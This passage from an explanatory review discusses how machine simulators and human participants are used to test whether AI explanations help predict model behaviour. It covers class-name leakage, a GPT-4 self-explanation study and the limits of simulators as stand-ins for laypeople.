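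Hiding the class names makes the simulator choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1", so it can't use what it knows about the task, but an explanation can then score well by revealing which class is which. The researchers tested an explanation that only names the class, such as "surgeon" for a biography. It beat every real concept method and scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation when the names were hidden, but made no significant difference when they were visible.

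That result also helps explain the small gains in the first test. The simulators could evidently use an explanation when they had no easier way to find the answer, so when the class names were visible, they probably relied on those instead. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, because the real explanations may also have contained little useful information.

The paper recommends using many of the model's errors and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge. The clearest gains came on labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". Researchers should also include an explanation that only leaks the class, try several simulators, and report the size of each effect over enough repeated runs. The simulators in these tests had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations,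 but they would also solve more of the tasks without them.

### People and simulators on the same questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) tested people and machine simulators on GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. The 28 volunteers were university students. Only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI, but 18 used language models frequently, so they were not typical laypeople.

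They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, and had to predict GPT-4's answer to the changed version. "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

With about 700 answers in each phase, the margin of error on the 2-point gain is roughly 5 points. Everyone did the no-explanation phase first, so practice may have contributed to the gain. The paper concludes that explanations help people, but it shows more clearly that they made people much more confident without making them much more accurate.

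The machine simulators seemed to benefit far more than people. Using explanations from three models, GPT-3.5 gained about 31 points on average and the more capable GPT-4.1 about 15. Much of the difference between simulators and people comes from the scoring, because simulators could decline to answer, which counted as a mistake, while people had to guess. On questions that changed a word like "all" to "some", seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of items GPT-4.1 answered from 39% to 66%, but its accuracy on the items it answered rose only from 84% to 85%.

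GPT-4's reasoning raised GPT-4.1's score by an average of 16 points across all seven ways of changing the questions. If GPT-4.1 had guessed at random whenever it declined to answer, the gain would have been about 7 points. That is still more than people gained, though the simulators' averages come from a larger set of questions.

GPT-3.5 gave the same prediction as people on about 60% of the questions they both answered, with or without explanations. For GPT-4.1, the average was 57%. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so neither simulator predicted individual human answers well, and the more capable GPT-4.1 was no better than GPT-3.5.

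People and GPT-4.1 also seemed to benefit on different questions. People gained most, 6 points, when the changed question included extra background facts. GPT-4.1 gained only 1 or 2 points on those questions from GPT-4's explanations, since it was already about 80% accurate without them. The human gain is based on 100 answers per phase and could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that researchers can use simulators to find out where explanations will help people.

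### From simulators to laypeople

If explanations help a machine simulator, and the test rules out leakage and general information about the task as the reason, then the explanations contain something a machine can use. People may still not find it: in the visual question-answering experiment, Grad-CAM maps helped a small network but not the crowdworkers.

A null result is even weaker evidence about people. The simulator may have made its predictions without using the explanation, or may have received it in a different form than people do. Language models receive attributions as lists of words or sentences, so they can't misread colours as people do. They also don't have to remember twenty heatmaps, because the whole learning phase stays in the prompt.

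The two direct comparisons of people and machine simulators involved researchers and students reading free text. Neither tested laypeople with heatmaps, and both found only limited agreement. A convincing validation would give laypeople and simulators the same heatmaps and test items, require an answer to every item, and check whether the same methods help both groups. Until then, researchers can use simulators' rankings of heatmap methods to choose which ones to test on people, but not as a substitute for those tests.

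Machine simulators are already useful for checking a test before people take it. If a simulator can predict most of the outputs without seeing the model's behaviour, many participants could probably do the same, and the test needs harder items. If an explanation that only names the output gets the best score, the test rewards leakage. Researchers can check for both problems with a few thousand model queries before they recruit anyone.
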